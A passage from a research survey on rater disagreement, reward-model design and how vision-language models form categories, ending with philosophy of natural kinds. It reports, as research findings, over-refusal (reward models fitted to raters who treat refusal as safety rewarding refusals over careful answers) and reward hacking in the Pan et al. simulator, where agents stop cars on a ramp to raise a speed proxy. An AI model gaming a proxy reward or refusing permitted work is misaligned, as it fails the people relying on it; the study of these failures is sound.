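The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, and formatting to 20% and 32%. Requests with more than one reasonable reading contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. The samples were small, and three of the researchers who independently coded 50 pairs from each dataset agreed only moderately. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about style, and raters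 can differ on style even when they sort answers the same way.

Safety ratings provide better evidence about categories. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted the "unsafe" verdicts, then compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. They distinguish three sources of disagreement:

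| Source | Example | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Task reading | Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to rate the model's response | clearer instructions |
| Category boundary | Some raters counted changing the subject, or asking a follow-up question, as unsafe | a rule about whether these count |
| Values | Age groups differed on how a model should handle misinformation | a decision about whose view to follow |

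These distinctions are useful, but the method can't reliably separate disagreements about boundaries from disagreements about values. When individual raters objected to a change of subject, the researchers attributed it to an unclear policy. In another conversation, a chatbot responded to a flat-earth believer by chatting about nature and asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it, and the researchers attributed much the same objection to a difference in values. They acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart. One could test which explanation is right by telling raters that a change of subject counts as safe, then seeing who still objects.

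Even in a reward model, a different interpretation of the task can look like a difference in values. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested whether reward models score morally acceptable actions above unacceptable ones. On one set of properly matched pairs, the highly ranked INF-ORM-70B did so 39.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. With instructions in the prompt, the figure was 99.6%.

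Refusal and related categories are hard to tell apart, even with written definitions. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a person and a language model sorted responses into categories that included compliance, refusal and "safe help". They agreed on 68.6% of the responses. Many of the 33 disagreements were about safe help, such as whether information accompanied by support resources counts. Others were mistakes. The language model labelled a joke as a refusal, and the person labelled an explanation about toy cars as one, although neither response declined to answer.

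Some disagreements come from different ontologies. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Either date can be correct, depending on which country a person takes the question to be about.

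In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so a method that keeps only one winner would discard an answer most people found acceptable. But participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each verdict had been an independent random draw with that probability, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% figure shows that people often accept several answers, but it isn't evidence that those answers reflect different cultural views. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of cultural differences.

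*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that ratings range from stable preferences to responses that reflect no preference at all, and that researchers lack tools to tell them apart.

### Can a reward model treat valid answers as equal?

Sometimes raters choose different answers because all of them are right. Malik and colleagues test this case with the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, their benchmark for reward models. It contains 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. The score combines two conditions:

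- Ordering: every valid answer scores higher than every invalid one.
- Margin: the gap between the valid and invalid answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest valid answers.

Suppose a reward model scores the valid answers "red", "green" and "violet" at 5.1, 4.9 and 4.6, and the best invalid answer, "pink", at 4.3. The ordering is right, but the model fails the margin condition because "violet" scores only 0.3 above "pink", while "red" scores 0.5 above "violet". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts 62% of raters would choose "red" over "violet" and only 57% would choose "violet" over "pink".

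If a chatbot gave each of the four answers once and the developer trained it using GRPO with these scores, the advantages would be +1.24 for "red", +0.58 for "green", −0.41 for "violet" and −1.40 for "pink". The chatbot would learn to avoid "violet", even though it is correct. If "pink" had scored 4.0, the reward model would have met both conditions, but "violet" would still have had an advantage of −0.12. Meeting the margin condition therefore reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it.

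Results on the subset vary widely. Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, LMUnit-llama3.1-70b scored highest, at 90.6. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average on the whole benchmark, scored 81.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored 67.2. Training data made a large difference. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 when trained on another and 87.6 when trained on both.

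Language models acting as judges may have an advantage here because they often give several responses the same rating on a scale from 1 to 10. The margin condition is easy to meet when all the valid answers have equal ratings.

The subset covers only questions where people should agree that the answers are equally good. In the benchmark's safety section, Malik and colleagues left out several kinds of request because people still debate how a model should respond to them. A high score therefore doesn't show that a reward model handles disagreement among raters well.

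Some later work drops the subset. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) excludes it because it is scored differently from the other five domains, and *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses only those five. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes the benchmark with all six. A five-domain average isn't comparable with a six-domain average, and it isn't lowered when a reward model has arbitrary preferences among correct answers.

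How a benchmark treats ties can also change its ranking of models. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score videos, counts it as an error when a model prefers neither of two videos. Leaving those pairs out instead moves VisionReward from seventh place to second and PickScore from second to fifth. Whether a tie should count as an error depends on whether one video is better.

### Rewarding the same goal through a different concept

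If raters treat refusal as the test for safety, a reward model fitted to their choices will reward refusals, even when a careful answer would prevent more harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a similar problem, ontological misspecification, in which the proxy reward used in training and the true reward the designer wants aim at the same concept but measure it differently. The paper distinguishes this from giving the right measures the wrong weights and from applying them in too few places.

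Pan and colleagues trained agents in simulators on nine faulty proxy rewards, then measured the true reward. In one test, which aimed to reduce congestion, the true reward used average commute time, but the proxy used average speed. Agents with small neural networks let their cars merge from a ramp onto a highway. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. This can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars could all merge and drive at 50 km/h. If one waits forever and the other 19 drive at 60, the average rises to 57 km/h, even though one driver never gets home.

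Four of the nine rewards were ontological misspecifications, and three of those led to a drop in the true reward, compared with two of the other five. This sample is too small to show that ontological errors are worse. The classification is also loose, since the "ontological" proxy in a simulated epidemic left out political cost, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

In another case, the right reward depends on whose goals count. An agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and its proxy reward was based on the patient's health risk. The true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, which Pan and colleagues describe as reflecting the view of a patient with little money. A richer patient might consider the proxy the right reward.

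Such errors are hard to catch by checking whether the two rewards usually agree. The true reward sometimes fell even though it was positively correlated with the proxy, and only the traffic example had a negative correlation. Pan and colleagues also tried three detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. On the traffic example, their AUCs were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. In the epidemic test, which included only 13 agents, they ranged from 0.45 to 0.88.

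*Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces faulty rewards to users' mistaken beliefs about the agent, and uses those possible causes to choose questions that reveal what the user wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ordering of outputs under the true objective. This definition covers every type of misspecification that Pan and colleagues describe, but it assumes there is one true ordering. If raters rank a refusal and an answer in opposite orders because they mean different things by "safe", there may be no shared ordering for the reward to preserve.

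### Do written rubrics help?

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response. To use one as a reward, a developer has a language model check each criterion and turns the results into a score, such as the share of criteria met. Rubrics can settle disputes about category boundaries. If raters disagree about whether changing the subject is safe, the developer can state in the rubric whether it is.

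But the criteria need interpreting too. In one prompt from the data Zhang and colleagues studied, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and another lists some. Suppose the rubric has three criteria: the response answers the question, warns against hurting the animal and suggests an alternative. If a response rejects the premise and meets the other two criteria, it scores 3/3 if rejecting the premise counts as an answer and 2/3 if it doesn't, so the raters' original dispute becomes a dispute about what counts as answering the question.

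*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how automatically written rubrics affect judging, though not training. The tests used the five RewardBench 2 domains other than Ties. The language model Qwen3-8B chose the best response 57.0% of the time without a rubric and 50.6% when it first wrote one for each question. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%.

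The averages combine gains in some domains with losses in others. With rubrics from a model trained to write them, Qwen3-8B improved from 30.0% to 37.8% at judging whether responses followed precise instructions, but fell from 69.6% to 42.4% on safety. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own rubrics also helped with precise instructions and hurt on safety, though the safety loss was smaller. In the safety domain, the correct choice is usually the refusal. A rubric written from a harmful request alone probably lists what a full answer would contain, so a refusal scores badly on it. Yue and colleagues did find that missing criteria (34.2%) and rigid or misaligned ones (24.1%) were common among the failures they sampled, although a language model classified those failures.

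Their alternative is to write one reusable guide per domain, based on 100 cases with known answers. This raised Qwen3-8B to 70.5% overall and 93.3% on safety. The guide and the test cases come from the same benchmark, so part of the gain probably comes from the judge learning this benchmark's criteria, which is helpful to a developer who shares them.

### Separate models for separate groups

Another remedy is to stop pooling ratings from different groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. The researchers then trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberal raters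 did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than those trained on conservative raters. Models trained on White raters did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black raters, and models trained on female raters did 3.4 points better than those trained on male raters.

The choice of raters affects the model, but raters in the same group, such as female raters, don't share one way of sorting answers. On toxicity, agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model of "female raters" therefore averages over many of the same disagreements as a model of all raters.

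Ali and colleagues also found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. This favours keeping disagreement in the training data, but the full set has about three ratings per response pair, and the extra data could explain some of the gain. A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily represent its raters better, since they disagreed about what was toxic.

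Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that a response counts as unsafe if any group would flag it. This keeps the majority from outvoting minorities' objections, but a chatbot trained this way would probably refuse more often than most raters want.

### Distributions instead of single scores

Zhang and colleagues used one model for all raters but had it predict a mean and a variance for each response's score, so the difference between two scores also has a distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference. Suppose the mean difference is 0. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call it a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will, while 23% will strongly prefer the first response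 and another 23% the second. A model that predicted only a single score for each response would give a difference of 0 in both cases.

Standard Bradley-Terry reward models needed help to identify the pairs that divide raters. The formula gives two answers a score difference of 0 when raters are evenly divided, but a reward model has to score new pairs without data on how raters divide over them. When Zhang and colleagues used small score differences to predict strongly divided pairs, the models had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Training on every individual choice instead of the majority vote made little difference.

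The mean-and-variance model reached 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, and it predicted raters' choices as accurately as before. A related model that predicts the whole spread of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65. These are real improvements, but both models would still miss many divided pairs. The variance doesn't show whether raters differ over style, category boundaries or values, or whether some just missed an error.

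A developer could use these predictions to exclude contested cases. Zhang and colleagues tried this on WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. They read the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive and found that 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. The judge always preferred the response that complied, so the benchmark penalises models that consistently refuse such requests. Removing the prompts would make the scores fairer, but the benchmark would then no longer measure how models handle contested requests.

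A model's confidence cannot safely replace data on human disagreement. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that in content moderation, a model can be less uncertain about the cases on which people disagree more. A system that sends only its uncertain cases to people may therefore decide cases of satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language by itself, even though human judgement matters most there.

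## How can one find out which concept a model is using?

Suppose a model calls a kayak a canoe. It may have mistaken the kayak for an open canoe, or it may use "canoe" for both kinds of boat, as many people in Britain do. One answer can't show which. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who believes that haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, and the pattern reveals the belief. An odd answer from a model is evidence of a different concept only if the model's other answers fit the same pattern.

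So far, tests have found more inconsistency than stable alternative ways of classifying things. Models that accept images often get a plant's species right but a broader category wrong, and language models sometimes reject examples they have just given. The best candidate for a stable alternative is image models' tendency to group things by appearance where people group them by meaning, though this tendency is less regular than it first seems.

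The table lists five tests, from weakest to strongest, for a model that really does use "canoe" for both boats:

| Test | What the model would do | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | answer "canoe" every time | a stable mistake |
| Ask related questions about the photo | say that the boat is a kayak, that it is a canoe, and that kayaks are canoes | a habit of saying yes |
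| Show new photos | call every kayak and every open canoe a canoe | a shared cue, such as a paddle |
| Ask for the odd one out of three | group a kayak with an open canoe and leave out a rowing boat | the choice of the third item |
| Probe or alter the model's internal representations | change its answers about both boats when researchers alter one shared representation | a change that also disturbs other things |

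### Repeated and related questions

If a model's answers switch between "canoe" and "kayak", it is probably guessing. Differences in how specific the answers are mean less. The experiment that drew 64 answers per photo showed that a model that usually says "boat" may still be able to say "kayak".

A model can also give stable answers to each question while its answers to different questions conflict. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. A model produced something, such as a list of examples of a concept, and then judged in a separate prompt whether its output met the description. When the researchers ran 200 of these tests five times each, an average of 92.3% of the runs gave the most common result for that test, compared with the 69% expected from coin flips.

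The models were less consistent with themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.89 when judging a single example of their own and 0.60 when judging a list of examples, perhaps because a list has more items that can fail. In one case, Gemini 2.5 offered the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example and listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked, but then answered that the example did not have all of them. Repeated runs mostly gave the same result, so random variation explains only a small part of such conflicts.

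In an earlier case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. This is evidence against a different concept, because a model using another concept of ABAB should have accepted its own poem. Mancoridis and colleagues found that seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but, after a correct definition, misclassified about 27% of examples. The misclassification rate is weaker evidence than the poem because experts supplied the labels, and a model could consistently apply a different concept of the sunk cost fallacy from theirs.

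These tests have two weaknesses. A model that tends to approve whatever it sees will look consistent whenever the consistent verdict is "yes", and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to distinguish this tendency from real consistency. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that consistency checks show that answers disagree, but not which answer is wrong or why.

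A model can also apply a wrong concept consistently. In a medical test, the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes that doctors had identified. The test included only ten models, so some other difference between them could explain this, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it.

### Do species, family and class fit together?

In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) asked vision-language models (language models that accept images) to classify the same photo at every level of a taxonomy. For an anemone fish, the correct answers were "anemone fish", "spiny-finned fish", "fish", "vertebrate" and "animal". Each question had four options from the same level, and the three wrong ones were the labels that an image-matching model rated most similar to the photo. The researchers built about a million such questions from six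 taxonomies.

Their main score, hierarchical consistent accuracy, is the share of photos for which a model gets every level right. Dividing it by the share with the right species shows how often a correct species came with a correct path:

| Model | Plants: species right | Plants: every level right | Plants: path right when species is right | Birds: path right when species is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
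| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6% | 17.7% | 42% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.0% | 32.8% | 60% | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.4% | 18.3% | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 19.2% | 45% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 35.5% | 56% | 94% |

The bird taxonomy has four levels and the plant taxonomy six, so a model has fewer chances to slip on birds.

Some of the correct species answers were lucky guesses. A model that knew half the plants and guessed the rest from four options would get 62.5% right, which is about GPT-4o's score. Luck could account for about 12 of the 27 points between GPT-4o's two plant scores. It can't account for the whole gap, because with randomly chosen wrong options, species accuracy rose to as much as 90% and the gap still exceeded 20 points.

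The score also measures agreement with the reference path, not consistency among the model's own answers. If a model mistakes one plant for another and then correctly gives the other plant's genus, family and order, its answers are consistent but it scores zero. Because every option comes from the reference taxonomy, the test can't reveal whether the model is using a different taxonomy.

Taxonomies differ even in biology. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* that the biodiversity database GBIF changed Squamata, the group that contains lizards and snakes, from an order to a class in 2022 and left the order level empty. A model that answered "class Reptilia, order Squamata" for every lizard and snake would be using the older scheme consistently. The researchers didn't ask for the order of reptiles, but exact matching against the database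 would presumably still mark "Reptilia" wrong as the class.

For everyday objects, the reference path is doubtful. On a taxonomy of artefacts from WordNet, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the correct most specific label 85.2% of the time but got the whole path right only 16.5% of the time. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* describes a question about a desktop computer where the options included "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", but only "machine" counted as correct. It also acknowledges that WordNet's middle levels are vague and that many photos show several objects. The plant and bird results are much better evidence of a fault in the models.

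### Is the language model to blame?

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the photo into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the answer. Tan and colleagues place the weakness in the language model, for open models only, and give several pieces of evidence:

- They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, on the image information at three points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probes identified both species and whole paths better than the model's own answers did, at all three points.
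- They replaced each photo with the name of the species, so that the model no longer had to recognise anything. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got only 64% of plant paths and 52% of animal paths right, and LLaVA-OneVision got 28% and 12%.
- When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on photos of plants, its score on plant paths rose by 20.7 points in the text-only test but by only 11.7 points with photos.

This is good evidence that the image encoder isn't the main problem. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' occasional claim that the language model lacks the knowledge. Probes recovered nearly perfect taxonomic paths from the language model's representation of the species name alone. The probes were trained on taxonomy labels, so some of the knowledge may have come from that training, but the result suggests that the model has much of the information but fails to use it. Adding the complete bird taxonomy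 to the prompt didn't solve the problem, though one would expect it to if the model only lacked facts.

A later experiment also suggests that a model failed to use knowledge it had. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* reports on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to list a plant's whole taxonomic path. On photos where it got the species right, the rest of the path was also right 79.1% of the time. When the prompt included the species name, this rose to 99.5%. The model had learned the taxonomy, but when it wasn't given the species name, its answers at different levels didn't always describe the same plant.

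Supplying the name is a useful test in general. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses it on factual questions about images, to separate failures to recognise something from failures to recall a fact about it. It warns that these categories are diagnoses based on behaviour and don't prove what caused an error.

GPT-4o, by contrast, got 97% to 99% of the plant, animal and bird paths right when given only names. Tan and colleagues therefore conclude that its errors on photos probably don't come from missing taxonomic knowledge.

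Newer open models still have the problem. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 19.2% on plant paths, lower than the older Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 24.6%. *Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 got only 2% to 3% of paths right after fine-tuning on one example per class.

The published figures for the strongest closed models don't show whether those models are inconsistent across levels. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash become less accurate as categories get finer. Rayeed and colleagues found the same in 18 open models, whose accuracy fell from 72% for the phylum to 12% for the scientific name. But a model can be sure of the phylum and unsure of the species without contradicting itself.

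### Does the concept carry over to new items?

A concept should apply to things the model hasn't seen before. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026), using broader categories that they had withheld from the image training. They connected an image encoder trained without text to Qwen3, a language model trained only on text, in versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector between them, using yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?"

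The training photos covered 1,216 specific kinds of thing in 53 broader kinds. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every positive example of a broader kind, so the projector never learned from a koala labelled "animal". The models still did better than chance when asked whether new photos showed an animal, a bird or a vehicle. When the researchers replaced the language model's learned weights with random ones, performance fell close to chance, so the knowledge that koalas are animals must have come from the language model.

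This is compatible with the finding that language models are the weak point in naming plant families. If the language model supplies the broader categories, any it lacks or fails to use will be missing from its answers about photos. "Bird" and "vehicle" are also much more common in ordinary text than the names of botanical orders.

The models weren't just applying a verbal rule that crows are birds. The researchers retrained them with shuffled labels in two ways:

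- They shuffled names within a category, so that photos of penguins carried the label "crow". The models identified birds about as well as before.
- They shuffled names across categories, so that photos of kayaks carried the label "crow" and photos of hummus the label "cardinal". Performance on the withheld categories fell to chance.

The broader concept therefore seems to need both the language model's knowledge of words and a set of images that resemble each other. Across the 53 categories, visual similarity predicted how well a model did, but the language model's score on the same relations in text didn't.

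In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues swapped whole categories, for example by giving bird names to photos of school supplies and vice versa. The models then applied the swapped categories to new photos with an F1 of 51.5, compared with 57.5 for the correct categories and 34.7 for chance. A model can thus apply even an absurd scheme to new items, so transfer shows that a concept is stable but not whether it is a good one.

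These were small models answering one kind of question, and doing better than chance is a low standard. Transfer can also depend on a cue that happens to accompany the concept. If a model calls every boat with a paddle a canoe, photos taken on water won't reveal this, but a photo of a kayak on the roof of a car might.

### Which things go together?

A model asked to name things may know a distinction but use different words for it. Similarity judgements avoid this problem. In the odd-one-out task, a person or model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Thousands of these choices can show which distinctions matter without anyone naming a category. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the THINGS collection contains 4.7 million such judgements of 1,854 objects from 12,340 people.

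Models often sort these objects much as people do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues gave the task to two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They summarised each set of choices with 66 dimensions, such as whether an object is related to animals, and the models' dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones.

But overall agreement can hide differences at particular levels of abstraction. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected separate human judgements for broad distinctions, fine distinctions and the boundaries between classes, then compared image models' choices with them. Random choices would match people's a third of the time.

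| Type of comparison | Image models' agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 62% |
| Items within one category | 46–63% | 66% |
| Class boundaries | 70–94% | 89% |

The models did best at the boundaries between classes, where ordinary classification training gives them direct practice. They did worst on broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants. One image classifier represented lizards much like some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better image models, or slightly better.

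*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found the same tendency by another method. People's choices depended more on what objects are, while image networks' choices depended more on how objects look. A stable alternative scheme would be expected to produce such a preference across many objects and in different studies. Grouping a green lizard with a leaf is also reasonable if the task is to sort by appearance. However, the study found that the networks' dimensions only approximated human ones and were less consistent than one would expect if each represented a single property, so the networks don't seem to sort by a tidy set of visual categories.

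It isn't clear whether a more human grouping makes a model better. Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained image models on simulated human judgements, which raised agreement on broad distinctions to between 66% and 69%. This is higher than people's agreement with each other because the models were compared with the majority choice. The retrained models also did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning a category from one example per class. But *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) extracted hierarchies from several models and found that the models with better recognition had hierarchies less similar to three human-made ontologies. The correlations were weak to moderate, and other differences between the models could explain them. Retraining the same model is a better test of cause and effect, but here it changed the amount of training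 as well as the grouping.

A model may also form broader or narrower groups than people do because it balances brevity and detail differently, which isn't necessarily a mistake. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares how people and language models compress concepts, gives the example of someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground and remembers "big scary dog near kids". The summary is short and useful but loses the breed and colour. The paper presents its measures as a proxy that doesn't capture every aspect of human abstraction.

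Similarity judgements also depend on what else is in the set. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) notes that tomato and milk go together if the third item is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. The number of objects can matter too. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested whether a model picks out the object with the unusual shape or the unusual colour. Its preferences were fairly steady with four or more objects, but with three it favoured shape more strongly, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Since the THINGS task always uses three objects, a preference found there needs checking with larger sets.

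### Can one look inside the model?

A probe of a model's internal representations shows only that information is present. Even if a probe can distinguish kayaks from open canoes, the model might not use that difference when it answers. Altering a representation is a stronger test, because a change in the answer shows that the model uses what was altered.

*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) tests which concept a model is using by inserting the representation of one subject into the model's processing of another. If that representation carries the subject's class, the model's answer about the class should change to match, while its answers about other attributes should stay the same. The other attributes were easier to preserve than the class was to change. This could mean that the model stores the class in several places, or that the swap altered the wrong one.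 A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, though a successful one is good evidence that it uses the representation.

Researchers must also decide which parts of a representation to examine. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. One feature might respond to boats and another to water. The researcher chooses the length of the list, which affects how finely it divides things, so the list can't simply be read as the model's ontology. For the same model, a small autoencoder may have one feature for boats where a larger one has separate features for kayaks and canoes, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

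Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give evidence that even a large autoencoder doesn't reach the model's basic units. They found that smaller autoencoders miss some information, and that features in larger ones often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. They sensibly suggest choosing a size that suits the task, but that means the size can't reveal how finely the model itself divides the world.

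Feature absorption is even more misleading. It happens when a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs the general one should respond to. For example, an autoencoder's vehicle feature might respond to cars and buses but not to bicycles, because the bicycle feature already encodes that a bicycle is a vehicle. Someone who looked only at the vehicle feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't count bicycles as vehicles.

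*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this with features for the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. Absorption was more common in autoencoders that had more features or used fewer at a time. Enlarging an autoencoder to see finer distinctions therefore makes false gaps in broad features more likely. The simplest way to check a suspected gap is to ask the model directly, for example whether a bicycle is a vehicle.

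## When is a different way of sorting things valid, and when is it an excuse?

Suppose every test shows that a model consistently uses "canoe" for both kayaks and open canoes. The grader still has to decide whether to accept "canoe" for a kayak, because a model can apply a useless category consistently. A developer whose model has scored badly also has a motive to say that it merely sorts things differently.

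A different way of sorting things is valid if the answers it produces are true and suit the task, and if a rule written before anyone saw the scores would give any model the same credit for them. It is an excuse if its only merit is that it makes one model's errors count as correct. Philosophers disagree about whether the world has categories of its own, but none of the main positions would make a false answer acceptable.

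### Does nature supply the categories?

Plato compared classification to butchery. A good classifier divides the world along lines that already exist, as a good butcher cuts an animal at its joints. The modern version of this idea is the theory of natural kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than the interests or actions of people. Chemical elements such as gold are the usual examples, and many people would add biological species.

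The main argument for this realism is that some categories support predictions and others don't. *Natural Kinds*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that on the realist view, people whose categories track real similarities can reason soundly from one member of a category to another. If an antivenom works on one sidewinder bite, it will probably work on the next. Knowing that two snakes were both photographed on a Tuesday supports no such prediction. Realism can therefore settle some disputes with a grader in biology. The ImageNet photo labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, regardless of what the label is for.

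But philosophers don't agree on what makes a kind natural. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* notes that even chemical elements may not qualify if every member of a kind must have a particular essence. Some philosophers therefore require only a cluster of shared properties. Others now define kinds partly by how well they help people make predictions. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, argues that this approach is defensible and compatible with treating kinds as conventions, but not with traditional realism. If he is right, benchmark builders who defend a label scheme as useful can't also claim that it matches divisions that exist in nature.

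Realism is also of little help with many everyday labels. People invented laptops, picket fences and mirrors, and no fact of nature determines whether a mirror includes its frame.

### Can several classifications be equally good?

A gardener who wants a hedge that stays green in winter groups the Norway spruce with the holly and leaves out the larch. A botanist groups the spruce with the larch, as a conifer, and leaves out the holly. Both groupings depend on real features of the trees, and neither is a mistake. The philosopher John Dupré calls his version of this view promiscuous realism. It holds that there are many overlapping sets of real kinds, and that which set to use depends on the purpose.

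Dupré took much of his evidence for pluralism from biologists' disputes about what a species is. Wilson replies in *Promiscuous Realism* that these disputes don't establish pluralism, because a single integrated account of species remains a real alternative. In his 1996 answer, also called *Promiscuous Realism*, Dupré grants that biologists may yet agree on one account, but he thinks the evidence against this is stronger than Wilson allows. He adds that biologists have not come up with a unique, privileged set of kinds, which makes the kinds of ordinary language more relevant than Wilson admits.

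Graders don't have to settle that dispute, because the gardener would still need the word "evergreen" even if biologists agreed on a single account of species. It is more useful to ask what makes a classification good. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2019), in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, object that most philosophical theories of kinds don't match the way scientists successfully classify things. As its name suggests, their own account requires a classification to serve a function and to be grounded in how things are. So an answer isn't acceptable merely because somebody could find a use for it, and calling a larch "evergreen" is wrong whatever the purpose.

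### Three objects or seven?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam extended pluralism to the question of how many objects exist. He imagined a world with only three individuals, a, b and c. One logician counts three objects. Another believes, as some Polish logicians did, that any two objects have a sum that is also an object. The second logician therefore also counts a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c, for a total of seven. With n individuals the total is 2ⁿ − 1, so five broccoli florets would count as 31 objects.

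Suppose that a is red all over and b is black all over. The sentence "Some object is partly red and partly black" is false if we count three objects and true if we count seven, because the seven include a+b. Putnam thought it made no sense to ask whether such sums really exist, but he also thought that once somebody has chosen a way of counting, they can still get the number of objects wrong. He later moved back towards realism, but according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy he still rejected the idea of a uniquely correct, mind-independent representation of objects.

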